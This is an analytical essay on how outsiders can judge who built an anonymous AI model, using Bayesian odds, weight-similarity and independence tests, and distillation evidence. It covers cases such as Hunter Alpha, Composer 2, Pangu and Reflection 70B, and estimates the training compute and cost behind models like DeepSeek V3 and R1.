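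The corrected odds are 2 × 3 = 6 to 1 in favour of DeepSeek, or an 86% probability that the model was DeepSeek's. That leaves a 14% chance of being wrong, which the outsider who treated the clues as independent had put at only 2%.

### The missing candidate

Even 86% is too high, because the calculation assumes that either DeepSeek or Z.ai built the model, and neither did. Limiting the candidates to those two is still realistic. The Express Tribune's report named only DeepSeek as a suspect, and Intelligibberish made the case for DeepSeek and for Z.ai, adding only that the model might come from somewhere else. Neither article mentions Xiaomi, though some users may have suggested it on forums.

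Xiaomi was not an obscure candidate, because it had released MiMo-V2-Flash, a model about a third the size of Hunter Alpha, in December 2025 (The Decoder, *Xiaomi launches three MiMo AI models to power agents, robots, and voice*).

Adding Xiaomi to the example as a third candidate, equally likely at the start, shows what difference this makes. We assume that a preview from Xiaomi was as likely as one from Z.ai to be a flagship, and as likely as one from DeepSeek to reason like R1 and state the same date. (The head of Xiaomi's team had worked at DeepSeek.) The odds between DeepSeek, Z.ai and Xiaomi become 6 : 1 : 3, and DeepSeek's probability falls from 86% to 60%. Other Chinese companies, such as Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, also had recent models. Adding these three on the same terms as Z.ai raises the total from 10 to 13 and lowers DeepSeek's probability to 6/13, or 46%.

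The whole fall from 86% to 46% comes from a longer list, without any new evidence about Hunter Alpha.

Ozkul's evidence would then have counted heavily against DeepSeek. Suppose the mismatch in token behaviour had a 10% chance of appearing if DeepSeek built the model and an 80% chance if anyone else did. DeepSeek's probability drops from 46% to about 10%, and Xiaomi's rises to 39%. On these numbers, an outsider who reasoned well would have rejected DeepSeek and thought Xiaomi the most likely builder, but would have been far from sure of it. The natural next step would have been to compare Hunter Alpha's token counts with those of Xiaomi's earlier models. By August testers had learned to do this, and included MiMo among the candidates when they counted Ox Alpha's tokens.

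The anonymous launch was also a reason to give lesser-known companies better starting odds. The Chinese technology outlet GeekPark discusses the motives for such launches in *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026). DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen already had a following among foreign developers, who had heard of many other Chinese teams but never tried their products. These developers might ignore a new model from one of those teams, but a free model with a mysterious codename makes them curious. If this is right, DeepSeek had less to gain from hiding its name than Xiaomi did, so the anonymous launch was weak evidence against DeepSeek.

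The argument for Z.ai in Intelligibberish's post had a different flaw. The blog noted that the account behind Hunter Alpha had earlier released Z.ai's Pony Alpha. But OpenRouter listed Hunter Alpha under its own name, and it groups previews from unrelated companies under one account. OpenRouter's *Stealth*, for example, lists both Z.ai's Ox Alpha and MiniMax's Space Bunny Alpha. A shared account is about equally likely whichever company made the model, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

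The mistake persisted after Xiaomi's announcement and influenced a later guess. In August, five months later, *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* still described Hunter Alpha as the debut of DeepSeek V4, and gave this as a reason to suspect that DeepSeek had built Ox Alpha.

### Resemblance through former staff

Luo Fuli, who runs Xiaomi's MiMo team, used to be a researcher at DeepSeek. The Standard quotes a post in which she wrote that people ask why her team moves so fast, and that she "saw it firsthand building DeepSeek R1".

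A researcher who changes employers leaves the old company's models and computers behind but still knows how the company trained those models. She knows which kinds of problems improved their reasoning, how the team rewarded good answers, and which experiments wasted months. If she uses this knowledge in her new job, the new company's model may reason in much the same way as the old company's. Dewhurst would be right that the resemblance came from the training, but it would still mislead anyone trying to identify the model's owner, because two companies would now be training models that way.

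Nobody has shown that this is what happened. The press reports rely on developers' impressions of Hunter Alpha's reasoning and don't include any measure of its similarity to R1's. DeepSeek had also published R1 and a paper on its training in January 2025, so other companies could imitate its reasoning without hiring anyone from DeepSeek. Luo's move made a resemblance more likely in a model from Xiaomi than in one from a company with no such connection, which is why the example treated the reasoning style as equally likely from Xiaomi and DeepSeek. But an outsider could have made that adjustment only if Xiaomi was already on their list of candidates. It helps to check where the chief suspect's former researchers now work and add those companies to the list.

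Staff who change companies have less effect on traits that a team carries over from its own earlier models. MiMo-V2-Pro, like MiMo-V2-Flash before it, has what Xiaomi calls hybrid attention. Attention is the part of a model that relates each token to others in the text, and it takes much more computation when the text is long. In the hybrid design, most layers relate each token only to nearby ones, and an occasional layer covers the whole text. MiMo-V2-Flash had five layers of the first kind for every one of the second, and MiMo-V2-Pro has seven. Hunter Alpha's reasoning reminded some users of DeepSeek, but its design came from Xiaomi's previous model, which fits Ozkul's finding that the architecture didn't look like DeepSeek's.

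Impressions of style can also conflict. After a preview called Union Alpha appeared on 16 September 2026, AI前线's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭* reported that one user thought it talked very much like GPT, while others compared its results with GLM-5.3-Flash's and decided that it belonged to the GLM family. At least one of these resemblances pointed to the wrong developer.

### How often is the leading guess right?

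Hunter Alpha is one of several anonymous previews whose developers later came forward. The table lists five from 2026 with a confirmed answer.

| Preview | Appeared | Leading guess | Actual developer | Time to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony Alpha | 6 February | Unclear | Z.ai (GLM-5) | 5 days |
| Hunter Alpha | 11 March | DeepSeek | Xiaomi (MiMo-V2-Pro) | 7 days |
| HappyHorse | April | Unclear | Alibaba | A few days |
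| Elephant Alpha | 13 April | Unclear | Ant Group (Ling-2.6-flash) | Unclear |
| Ox Alpha | 20 August | Z.ai | Z.ai (GLM-5.3-Flash) | 6 days |

HappyHorse makes videos and briefly took first place on a public ranking, ahead of models from ByteDance and Kuaishou. The answers for HappyHorse and Elephant Alpha come from 极客公园, and Elephant Alpha's launch date comes from AI Engineer Programming's *Elephant Alpha*. The table leaves out Healer Alpha, which was an early version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Omni, according to OpenRouter's *Healer Alpha*. It appeared on the same day as Hunter Alpha and users discussed the two together, so counting both would count one mistake twice.

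Only Hunter Alpha and Ox Alpha had a clear favourite, and one of those two favourites was right. Two cases are very weak evidence of how often leading guesses are right in general. If every success rate from 0% to 100% seemed equally plausible beforehand, one success in two attempts leaves a 90% range of about 14% to 86%. At least one person, davedean, correctly guessed who built Pony Alpha, using token counts. Counting that guess as the favourite would give two successes in three and a range of about 25% to 90%, which is only slightly narrower.

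The cases are also a poor sample. Each developer came forward, most within about a week, and probably intended to from the start. The table can't include developers who never come forward, or guesses about their models, right or wrong. The cases aren't independent either, because Pony Alpha's release as GLM-5 gave testers the vocabulary that later matched Ox Alpha.

Token counts led to Z.ai for Pony Alpha and Ox Alpha and gave Ozkul a reason to reject DeepSeek for Hunter Alpha, while rumoured specifications and reasoning style led to the wrong company. But measurements can also mislead, since the theory that Microsoft had built Ox Alpha came from a tokenizer analysis. Finding out how reliable each method is would require collecting guesses before the reveal, recording a date, method and probability for each, and keeping the ones about previews that nobody ever claims.

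## How many developers stand behind one model?

The guessing about Hunter Alpha ended with one developer, Xiaomi. Some other models have two or more developers behind them, because a company can use another developer's work in several ways. It can take a published base model and train it further. It can copy another model's weights, the parameter values learned in training, and release them as its own. It can distil another model by training its own model on the other's answers. Or it can train nothing and run an interface that passes every request to another company's model and returns the reply under a new name.

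| What the company did | Weights | Token counts | Answers | Best evidence against independent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained another's base model further | Related to the base | Usually the base's | May drift far from the base's | A weight comparison, or a model name left in the software |
| Copied the weights | The same or nearly so | The original's | Nearly the original's | A weight comparison, or a rare skill that both models have |
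| Distilled another model | Unrelated to the teacher's | Usually the company's own | Resemble the teacher's | The teacher's access records |
| Relayed requests | None of its own | The hidden model's | The hidden model's | Matching replies from both services, or the hidden model's access records |

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, describe a case in which a rare skill exposed a copied model. Investigators linked Llama3-V to the Chinese model MiniCPM by asking for the modern equivalents of oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient Chinese script. Few developers would train a model to read this script, so finding the same skill in a second model suggested copying.

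The first two rows of the table differ mainly in what the company admits and what the licence allows. Comparing the models' weights gives much the same result whether the weights were shared in an open collaboration, licensed or stolen.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

In March 2026 Cursor, the San Francisco maker of an AI code editor, released a programming model called Composer 2. It scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, against 58.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Cursor didn't mention at the launch that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI in Beijing. Anyone who inferred the developer from the score alone would have credited Cursor with training a near-frontier model from scratch.

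Users soon noticed references to Kimi. In *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum, one customer wrote that people had seen the underlying model's name in a web address the software used, and asked why Cursor hadn't credited Kimi. The model's licence requires a product to display the Kimi name prominently if it has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month.

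Cursor then confirmed the link. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. By that figure, Cursor used about three times as much compute as Moonshot. The Decoder instead reports that Robinson said the base accounted for a quarter of the pretraining. In that case, the base's share of the total compute would be even smaller, because the total also includes Cursor's reinforcement learning.

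Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company used that compute. Cursor's researchers compared several base models on coding knowledge and similar tests and chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. They trained it further, mostly on code, then had it attempt many realistic programming tasks and adjusted the weights based on the quality of the solutions. For the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor kept the same base and said its own share of the compute was 85%, according to the newsletter *Model Drop* (2026).

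These shares are Cursor's own figures, and compute alone doesn't determine how much credit each company deserves. Moonshot had already chosen the architecture, gathered the general training text and taken the risk that a very large training run would fail, so Cursor could start from a model that it knew worked. Composer 2 effectively has two developers, and an estimate of what it costs to build such a model from scratch has to include both companies' spending.

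### The correlation between Pangu and Qwen

Huawei denied a similar link in the summer of 2025. On 30 June it published Pangu Pro MoE, which it said it had trained on its own Ascend chips. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper accusing the company of starting from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model, in which only a few of many alternative blocks, called experts, process each token. Qwen2.5-14B has no experts, but HonestAGI suspected Huawei of upcycling, which means copying parts of an ordinary model several times to make the experts and then continuing to train.

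The paper, by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, compares the attention parts of the two models, because upcycling leaves these in place. Each layer has four attention matrices, known as query, key, value and output. HonestAGI took one of the four, say the query matrix, and calculated the standard deviation of its entries in each layer, a measure of how widely they are spread. This gives one number per layer, and so a curve from the first layer to the last. The statistic is the correlation between the two models' curves:

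ρ = corr(σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_L in model A; σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_L in model B)

A correlation of 1 means the curves have exactly the same shape, and 0 means they have no linear relation. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the 12 models compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). But it said the team had used other open-source code, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Using someone's code doesn't require using their weights, because code sets out how to build and train a model, and two teams can run the same code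 from different random starting values and get unrelated weights.

HonestAGI deleted its analysis from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy. Huawei had published Pangu's weights, so other people could recalculate the 0.927 figure, but interpreting it was harder.

### Can unrelated models score as high?

The main objection to the statistic is that two models can have similar curves without sharing any weights. Suppose the standard deviations in four layers are 1, 2, 3 and 5 in one model and 2, 4, 7 and 9 in another. The correlation is 0.97 because both sets of numbers rise with depth. Real models have dozens of layers, but their curves are often smooth, so neighbouring layers add little independent information. If similar training methods tend to produce similar curves, unrelated models will sometimes correlate strongly.

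HonestAGI's own results give some support to this. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, and the paper describes those models as sharing training infrastructure and methods. A shared method might therefore explain a score not far below Pangu's, though Huawei and Alibaba had less in common than two teams at Alibaba.

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, later tested the same statistic on a larger collection of open models. Scores for pairs from unrelated developers overlapped substantially with scores for pairs from the same series, such as the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and a threshold of 0.92 didn't separate the two groups. But Chen, Shang and Liu had rescaled the scores, so their 0.92 may not correspond to HonestAGI's. The statistic still gave high scores to models that shared a base. The study is good evidence that unrelated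 models can score fairly high, but much weaker evidence that they often reach 0.927.

Chen and colleagues propose a replacement that separates the groups better. For each matrix, they take the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The weights usually average about zero, in which case this is the standard deviation times a constant, and multiplying by a constant doesn't change a correlation. The replacement is therefore close to HonestAGI's statistic with three more matrices added from each layer, and most of the improvement probably comes from those matrices.

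Zhang and Goldstein tested HonestAGI's statistic on LeaFBench, a collection of model pairs with known relationships. It identified 99.2% of related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs as related. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because Chen and colleagues were trying to distinguish unrelated pairs from same-series pairs, which is harder than distinguishing unrelated pairs from direct descendants.

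### Why the false-positive rate matters

The false-positive rate is the proportion of unrelated pairs that a test wrongly reports as related. Suppose an outsider puts the odds at 20 to 1 against Huawei having used Qwen's weights, then learns that the test reports the pair as related. With the LeaFBench rates, the likelihood ratio is 0.992 / 0.01, or about 99, and the odds become roughly 5 to 1 in favour, a probability of 83%. If the false-positive rate were 5% instead, the likelihood ratio would be about 20 and the probability only 50%. The similarity score is 0.927 in both cases, so the outsider also needs the false-positive rate to judge how far to change their mind.

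Comparing a model with more candidates also raises the chance of a false match. In its largest comparison, HonestAGI compared Pangu with 11 other models. If the comparisons were independent and each had a false-positive rate of only 1%, a model derived from none of the 11 would still match at least one about 10% of the time. This correction doesn't apply if HonestAGI already suspected Qwen2.5-14B for some other reason.

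The weight measurements make the plagiarism accusation look more likely to be true, but they are weak evidence for it, because the correlation covers only a few dozen numbers per matrix and the models contain billions of weights that could be compared.

Running the test on many pairs of models known to be unrelated is one way to estimate its false-positive rate. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that combines HonestAGI's statistic with three other comparisons. It identified the right parent for all 13 derived models in its benchmark and flagged none of the 107 unrelated pairs. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that this means only "no errors at this scale". If the pairs were independent, zero errors in 107 would still be compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 2.8%, at 95% confidence. The tool compares each new model with 37 reference models, so at that rate a model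 unrelated to any of them would produce about one false match per scan on average.

The number of unrelated models also limits how strong a result can be. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) calls two models related if their score is higher than that of every unrelated model in a comparison set. With n unrelated models in the set, another unrelated model has up to a 1 in (n + 1) chance of scoring highest by luck. In the paper's case study of models built like Meta's LLaMA-2, all ten verdicts were right, but the set had only seven unrelated models, so the chance of a false match could be as high as 1 in 8. Limiting that chance to 5% would take at least 19.

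### A test with a false-positive rate built in

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way around the shortage of unrelated models. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, small components that respond to different patterns in the text. The order of these units is arbitrary, because shuffling them and rearranging their connections to match leaves the model giving exactly the same answers.

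Training starts from random values and normally treats all units alike, so the fifth unit in one model is no more likely to resemble the fifth unit in a separately trained model than any other unit there. If the second model is a further-trained copy of the first, the two fifth units usually do resemble each other, because further training changes the units but not their order. The test pairs each unit in the first model with a similar one in the second, using every unit once, and then checks whether the pairing follows the original order.

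With only four units there would be 24 possible orders, all equally likely if the models were independent, so a perfect match would happen by luck once in 24 attempts. With ten units, it would happen about once in 3.6 million. The researchers convert the agreement in each layer to a p-value, the probability that independent models would agree at least that closely, and combine the p-values across layers. An investigator who accuses only when the combined p-value is below 1% will wrongly accuse 1% of independent models. That rate follows from the mathematics, so it doesn't depend on having a good sample of unrelated models.

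Zhu and colleagues tried this on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture, of which 69 pairs were related. They identified every related pair, including Llama 2 and Llemma, a descendant that other researchers had trained on a further 750 billion tokens. The p-values for Llama 2's descendants were too small for the computer's usual number format. The team also trained two models on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting values and the order of the data. They compared the two models at four stages with four versions of the test. Only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, at 0.027, which is about what chance would produce, so near-identical training didn't cause a false match.

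The guarantee holds only if both models have the same architecture, and someone who wants to hide a copy can defeat the test by shuffling the units after training. For such cases the team devised a second test, which lines up the units first and can compare models with different architectures. It has no mathematical guarantee, but on the 141 unrelated pairs its results were distributed much as true p-values would be. It also identified which layers of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2-3B. The second test would suit Pangu and Qwen better, since their architectures differ.

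Even a perfect result on an ancestry test would not show which company copied the other, because these tests generally treat the two models symmetrically, as Thakur and Khoury point out about theirs. Only release dates or other records can show that. The tests also need both models' weights, and a developer that offers its model only as a service doesn't have to provide them.

### Training on another model's answers

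A distilled model can imitate its teacher closely without containing any of the teacher's weights. Zhu and colleagues count such a pair as independent, because the student starts from its own random values. Thakur and Khoury trained nine students to imitate their teachers' outputs, and their test correctly found no shared ancestry in any of them. The models were small, the largest with about 30 million parameters. A weight test can therefore rule out copied weights, but it can't show whether a company used another model's answers.

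Fingerprints taken from a model's answers have the opposite problem. During distillation, the student model learns to predict the next token in the teacher's text. If the teacher begins 30% of its answers with the same phrase, the student minimizes its error by giving that phrase a probability of about 30%. The student therefore picks up the teacher's habits, and a tester who looks for the most similar known model may find the teacher and mistake its developer for the student's. Distillation doesn't change the student's tokenizer, so token counts can still point to the company that trained the student.

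Similar answers don't prove distillation, either. Zhang and Goldstein cite research in which models of different origin gave nearly identical replies to open-ended questions. Models with a common origin can also differ. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama's text predictions resembled Llama 2's less than those of two independently trained models did, even though Meta derived CodeLlama from Llama 2.

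The company that runs the teacher has better evidence, because it can see who is asking. On 23 February 2026, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese developers of extracting Claude's abilities in breach of its terms. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | Stated basis for naming the developer |
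|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, request data traced to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, computer use, images | Request data that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and tool use | Request data, infrastructure, timing that fitted its product plans |

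Anthropic also cited internet addresses and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It reported that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. This evidence concerns accounts and people, so it avoids the weakness of guessing from a model's style. But Anthropic didn't include the underlying records in its post. It also isn't a neutral source, because it competes with all three companies and used the findings to argue for export controls.

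The case is also stronger for some companies than for others. A developer could conceivably have 150,000 exchanges with a competitor's model just to measure it, although some of the DeepSeek prompts that Anthropic describes do look like attempts to produce training data, since they asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Thirteen million exchanges aimed at a few skills are much harder to explain as testing.

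None of these figures shows how much the three companies' models gained. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 30 trillion that Z.ai used for GLM-5.3-Flash. That is far too little to replace base training, though a small amount of well-chosen text can have a large effect in the later stages. Anthropic's claim that the Chinese companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models may be right, but a count of exchanges can't establish it.

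Distillation is also common. Anthropic calls it legitimate when a company distills its own models, and Lichtenberg (2026) placed the accusation in a long debate about the line between fraud and standard industry practice. Distillation can add a third developer to a model that already has two. If some of Claude's answers went into Kimi K2.5, which Anthropic's post doesn't establish, then Composer 2 draws on work by Moonshot, Cursor and Anthropic.

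### Reflection 70B and the suspected relay

In September 2024 Matt Shumer, the founder of a writing-software start-up, announced Reflection 70B as the world's best open model. VentureBeat reported that he had built it on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with training data from Glaive, a start-up founded by Sahil Chaudhary. Shumer never claimed to have trained the base model, but it was surprising how much two people said they had improved it.

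Independent testers couldn't reproduce the results with the weights Shumer had published. He uploaded them again, then offered access to a hosted version. The article *Reflection 70B* recounts that users posted screenshots they took as proof that this service was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later that it was switching between Claude, OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Llama model. If they were right, the hosted version's good answers were no evidence of what Shumer and Chaudhary had built.

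Chaudhary admitted that month that he couldn't reproduce the advertised scores, according to Tom's Guide's *The Reflection 70B model held huge promise for AI* (2024). Shumer eventually conceded that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported" (The Decoder, 2024). In a later post-mortem, Chaudhary denied that the service had ever used Claude or filtered words out of its replies. According to VentureBeat, he said that the service had run on Glaive's computers, Shumer had no access to the code or servers, and some of the strange behaviour was reproducible.

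His denial is hard to judge from the screenshots, because a model trained on text from Claude may also call itself Claude. Published weights allow a better test, because anyone can run them on a computer with no internet connection, where a relay can't work. If the same odd replies appear there, the model is producing them. If they appear only in the hosted service, the operator is running something else, though not necessarily Claude. Token counts could narrow that down, and Anthropic could have looked for the requests in its own records.

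Whatever was behind the hosted service, the model that people could download didn't match the benchmark results Shumer had claimed, so Reflection 70B was no evidence that two people could match the best closed models of 2024.

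## How well can outsiders estimate the compute and money behind a model?

Reflection 70B attracted attention partly because people assume that training a model as good as the best ones takes a great deal of computing power and money. Outsiders can estimate the training compute fairly closely if the developer has published the number of active parameters and training tokens. The money is harder to estimate, because the final training run is only part of what a developer spends. A test score alone gives very little idea of either.

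### Two estimates of training compute

The usual formula is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To process one token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each active parameter, which makes 2 operations. During training the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter, and this takes about 4 more.

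DeepSeek published both numbers for V3, its model of December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. This gives

C ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Someone who used the total number of parameters by mistake would have got 6 × 10²⁵, about 18 times too much.

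Outsiders can also start from the hardware:

C = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 chip that NVIDIA made to comply with US export rules. Base training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or about 54 days. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by the research institute Epoch AI, takes the H800's peak speed as 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Running at that speed throughout, the chips would have done 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴, which implies a utilisation of 23%.

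Some people suspected DeepSeek of understating the compute it had used, and the hardware calculation can test this. If DeepSeek had claimed only 500,000 chip-hours, the chips would have had to run at about 120% of their peak speed, which is impossible. The hours it did report imply a utilisation of 23%, which is possible, though rather low. Epoch AI attributed the low figure to V3's mixture-of-experts design. In most layers, each token is processed by eight experts on different chips, so the chips must exchange a lot of data. Epoch AI concluded that DeepSeek's reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of this kind.

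The calculation can't prove that DeepSeek reported everything honestly. Anyone can count the parameters, because DeepSeek published the weights, but the numbers of tokens and chip-hours come from the company itself. The peak speed is also uncertain, since Epoch AI had to assume which version of the H800 DeepSeek owned. If the true peak was a third higher than assumed, the utilisation was 17%.

For V3, the utilisation is a result of the calculation, but an outsider who knows only the chips and the time has to assume a value. Assuming 20% to 40% would have given between 2.9 × 10²⁴ and 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3, which is still close enough for most purposes. Outsiders can sometimes roughly estimate the number of chips from satellite images and power records, without a figure from the developer.

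### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

DeepSeek converted its chip-hours into money at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Base training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Further training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Headlines rounded this to $6 million and presented it as the cost of V3, which DeepSeek hadn't claimed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the total excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also excludes salaries. V3 learned some of its reasoning by distillation from a DeepSeek R1-series model, and the 5,000 chip-hours of further training can't have covered training that model.

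In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis said they thought the headline figure was badly misleading. They compared it to treating the price of one part as the cost of the whole product. A team had spent several months developing one of V3's main innovations, a way of reducing the memory that attention needs. They believed that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, shared access to about 50,000 NVIDIA chips of the H100's generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million.

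This estimate is harder to check than DeepSeek's. Patel and colleagues don't explain in the public part of their article how they arrived at 50,000, and they refer readers to their firm's own model of the chip market for the details.

The two figures are compatible. Suppose the 50,000 chips run day and night for four years, and the $944 million pays for operating them over that time. That makes 1.75 billion chip-hours for about $2.5 billion, or $1.45 an hour. At that rate, V3's 2.788 million chip-hours would cost about $4 million, somewhat less than DeepSeek's own figure. The V3 run would have used less than 0.2% of the chip-hours available over the four years. The important unknown is how much of the rest went into experiments that V3 depended on. High-Flyer also used the chips for trading, and DeepSeek used them to serve its models and for other research.

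### The cost of R1

DeepSeek built R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, on V3's base model. The company didn't say at first how much the additional training cost, so outsiders tried to estimate it.

In each step of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question in a batch, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Epoch AI inferred from DeepSeek's paper that there were about 8,000 steps and that answers averaged 4,000 tokens. The paper didn't include the batch size, so Epoch AI used the numbers from an earlier DeepSeek project, 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. The total comes to about 2.1 trillion tokens.

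Epoch AI estimated that each token took 8 operations per active parameter, 4 to generate it and 4 to learn from it. Generating a token normally takes 2, but V3's form of attention roughly doubles this for texts of that length. This came to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or $1 million at V3's utilisation. Epoch AI didn't know whether a second round of reinforcement learning had cost as much as the first, and settled on $1 million for all the training that turned V3 into R1. It named the batch size as its biggest source of uncertainty.

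DeepSeek disclosed the cost when *Nature* published the R1 paper later that year. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, it was the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. According to the updated *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek ran 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, a first version, and for about 80 hours to train R1 itself. It used another 5,000 chip-hours to prepare example answers. The total was about 147,000 chip-hours, again at $2 each.

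The $1 million estimate was therefore three to four times too high, which is reasonable given that one of the main inputs was a guess. The compute estimate was less accurate. Even at peak speed, 512 chips could have done only 5.5 × 10²³ operations in 198 hours, less than the 6 × 10²³ that Epoch AI had calculated for that stage. At V3's utilisation, they would have done about 1.3 × 10²³. So chip-hours set an upper limit on compute even when the utilisation is unknown.

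Patel and colleagues instead thought that DeepSeek had left out R1's compute on purpose, because the figure would have shown that the company owned more chips than its public image suggested. The figure, when it came out, showed that R1's run used 512 chips, a quarter of the number that trained V3. They may still be right about how many chips DeepSeek had, but the missing figure was poor evidence for it.

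Like the $5.6 million figure, the $294,000 figure leaves out earlier experiments. For the $294,000, these were DeepSeek's first trials of the method, on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, using older A100 chips. Other groups' attempts to reproduce R1 provide a separate check on the method's cost.

The DeepSeek figures answer different questions:

| Question | Figure | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
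| What would it cost to rent the chips for V3's final training? | $5.6 million | DeepSeek |
| What would it cost to rent the chips that turned V3 into R1? | $294,000 | DeepSeek |
| What did the servers available to DeepSeek cost? | About $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them | Patel and colleagues |
| What did V3 cost in all, with salaries and failed experiments? | Unknown | Nobody |

The $5.6 million is most relevant to a company that wants to follow V3's published recipe and expects to get it right the first time. A company that has to discover such a recipe needs the total cost, which nobody outside DeepSeek can work out from these figures. The $1.6 billion is more useful for estimating what DeepSeek could train next.

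### GLM-5.3-Flash and Grok 4

Z.ai has published enough to apply the formula to GLM-5.3-Flash, the model behind Ox Alpha:

C ≈ 6 × 18 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This estimate is almost the same as the one for V3 but less certain, because Z.ai's *GLM-5.3-Flash* gives the size of the training data but not how many times the model went through it. Two full passes would double the estimate, and using only half the data would halve it. The estimate also leaves out all training after the base stage.

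If Z.ai's chips did as much work per dollar as DeepSeek's, base training cost about $5.3 million. This figure is rough because Z.ai hasn't said which chips it used. News Anyway (2026) reports that Z.ai, which is listed in Hong Kong, spent 3.18 billion yuan (roughly $450 million) on research and development in 2025. The estimated training cost is little more than 1% of that.

The company's accounts include every model and experiment it worked on that year, so they overstate the cost of any one model. The formula understates the cost because it covers only a single successful run. The true cost of developing GLM-5.3-Flash probably lies between $5.3 million and a year's research budget, which is a very wide range.

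Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is roughly 150 times the figure for GLM-5.3-Flash, which came out 13 months later. The true ratio is probably smaller because the GLM-5.3-Flash figure covers only base training, but the later training would have to be enormous to close the gap. On Z.ai's own coding benchmark, GLM-5.3-Flash scored 29.0 at its highest effort setting, against 29.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. An outsider could not have inferred from a result like this that the model had used so much less compute than Grok 4.

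### Why test scores are a poor guide to compute

Developers keep finding better architectures, training data and training methods, so they need less compute each year to reach the same level of ability. This is called algorithmic progress. If the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it is

C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ

where C₀ is the compute it took at the start. Published estimates of g run from about 3 to about 60. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate of 4, and report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for 10.

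The choice of g matters a great deal. Suppose a model takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If g is 3, another developer could match it a year later with 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If g is 60, 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough. After two years, the two estimates differ by a factor of 400.

Part of the disagreement is probably about what to measure. A developer at the frontier has to discover new methods, while followers can copy published ones and train on better models' answers. The cost of catching up therefore tends to fall faster than the cost of getting there first. But outsiders looking at an anonymous model don't know whether its builder is a leader or a follower, so they don't know which value of g to use.

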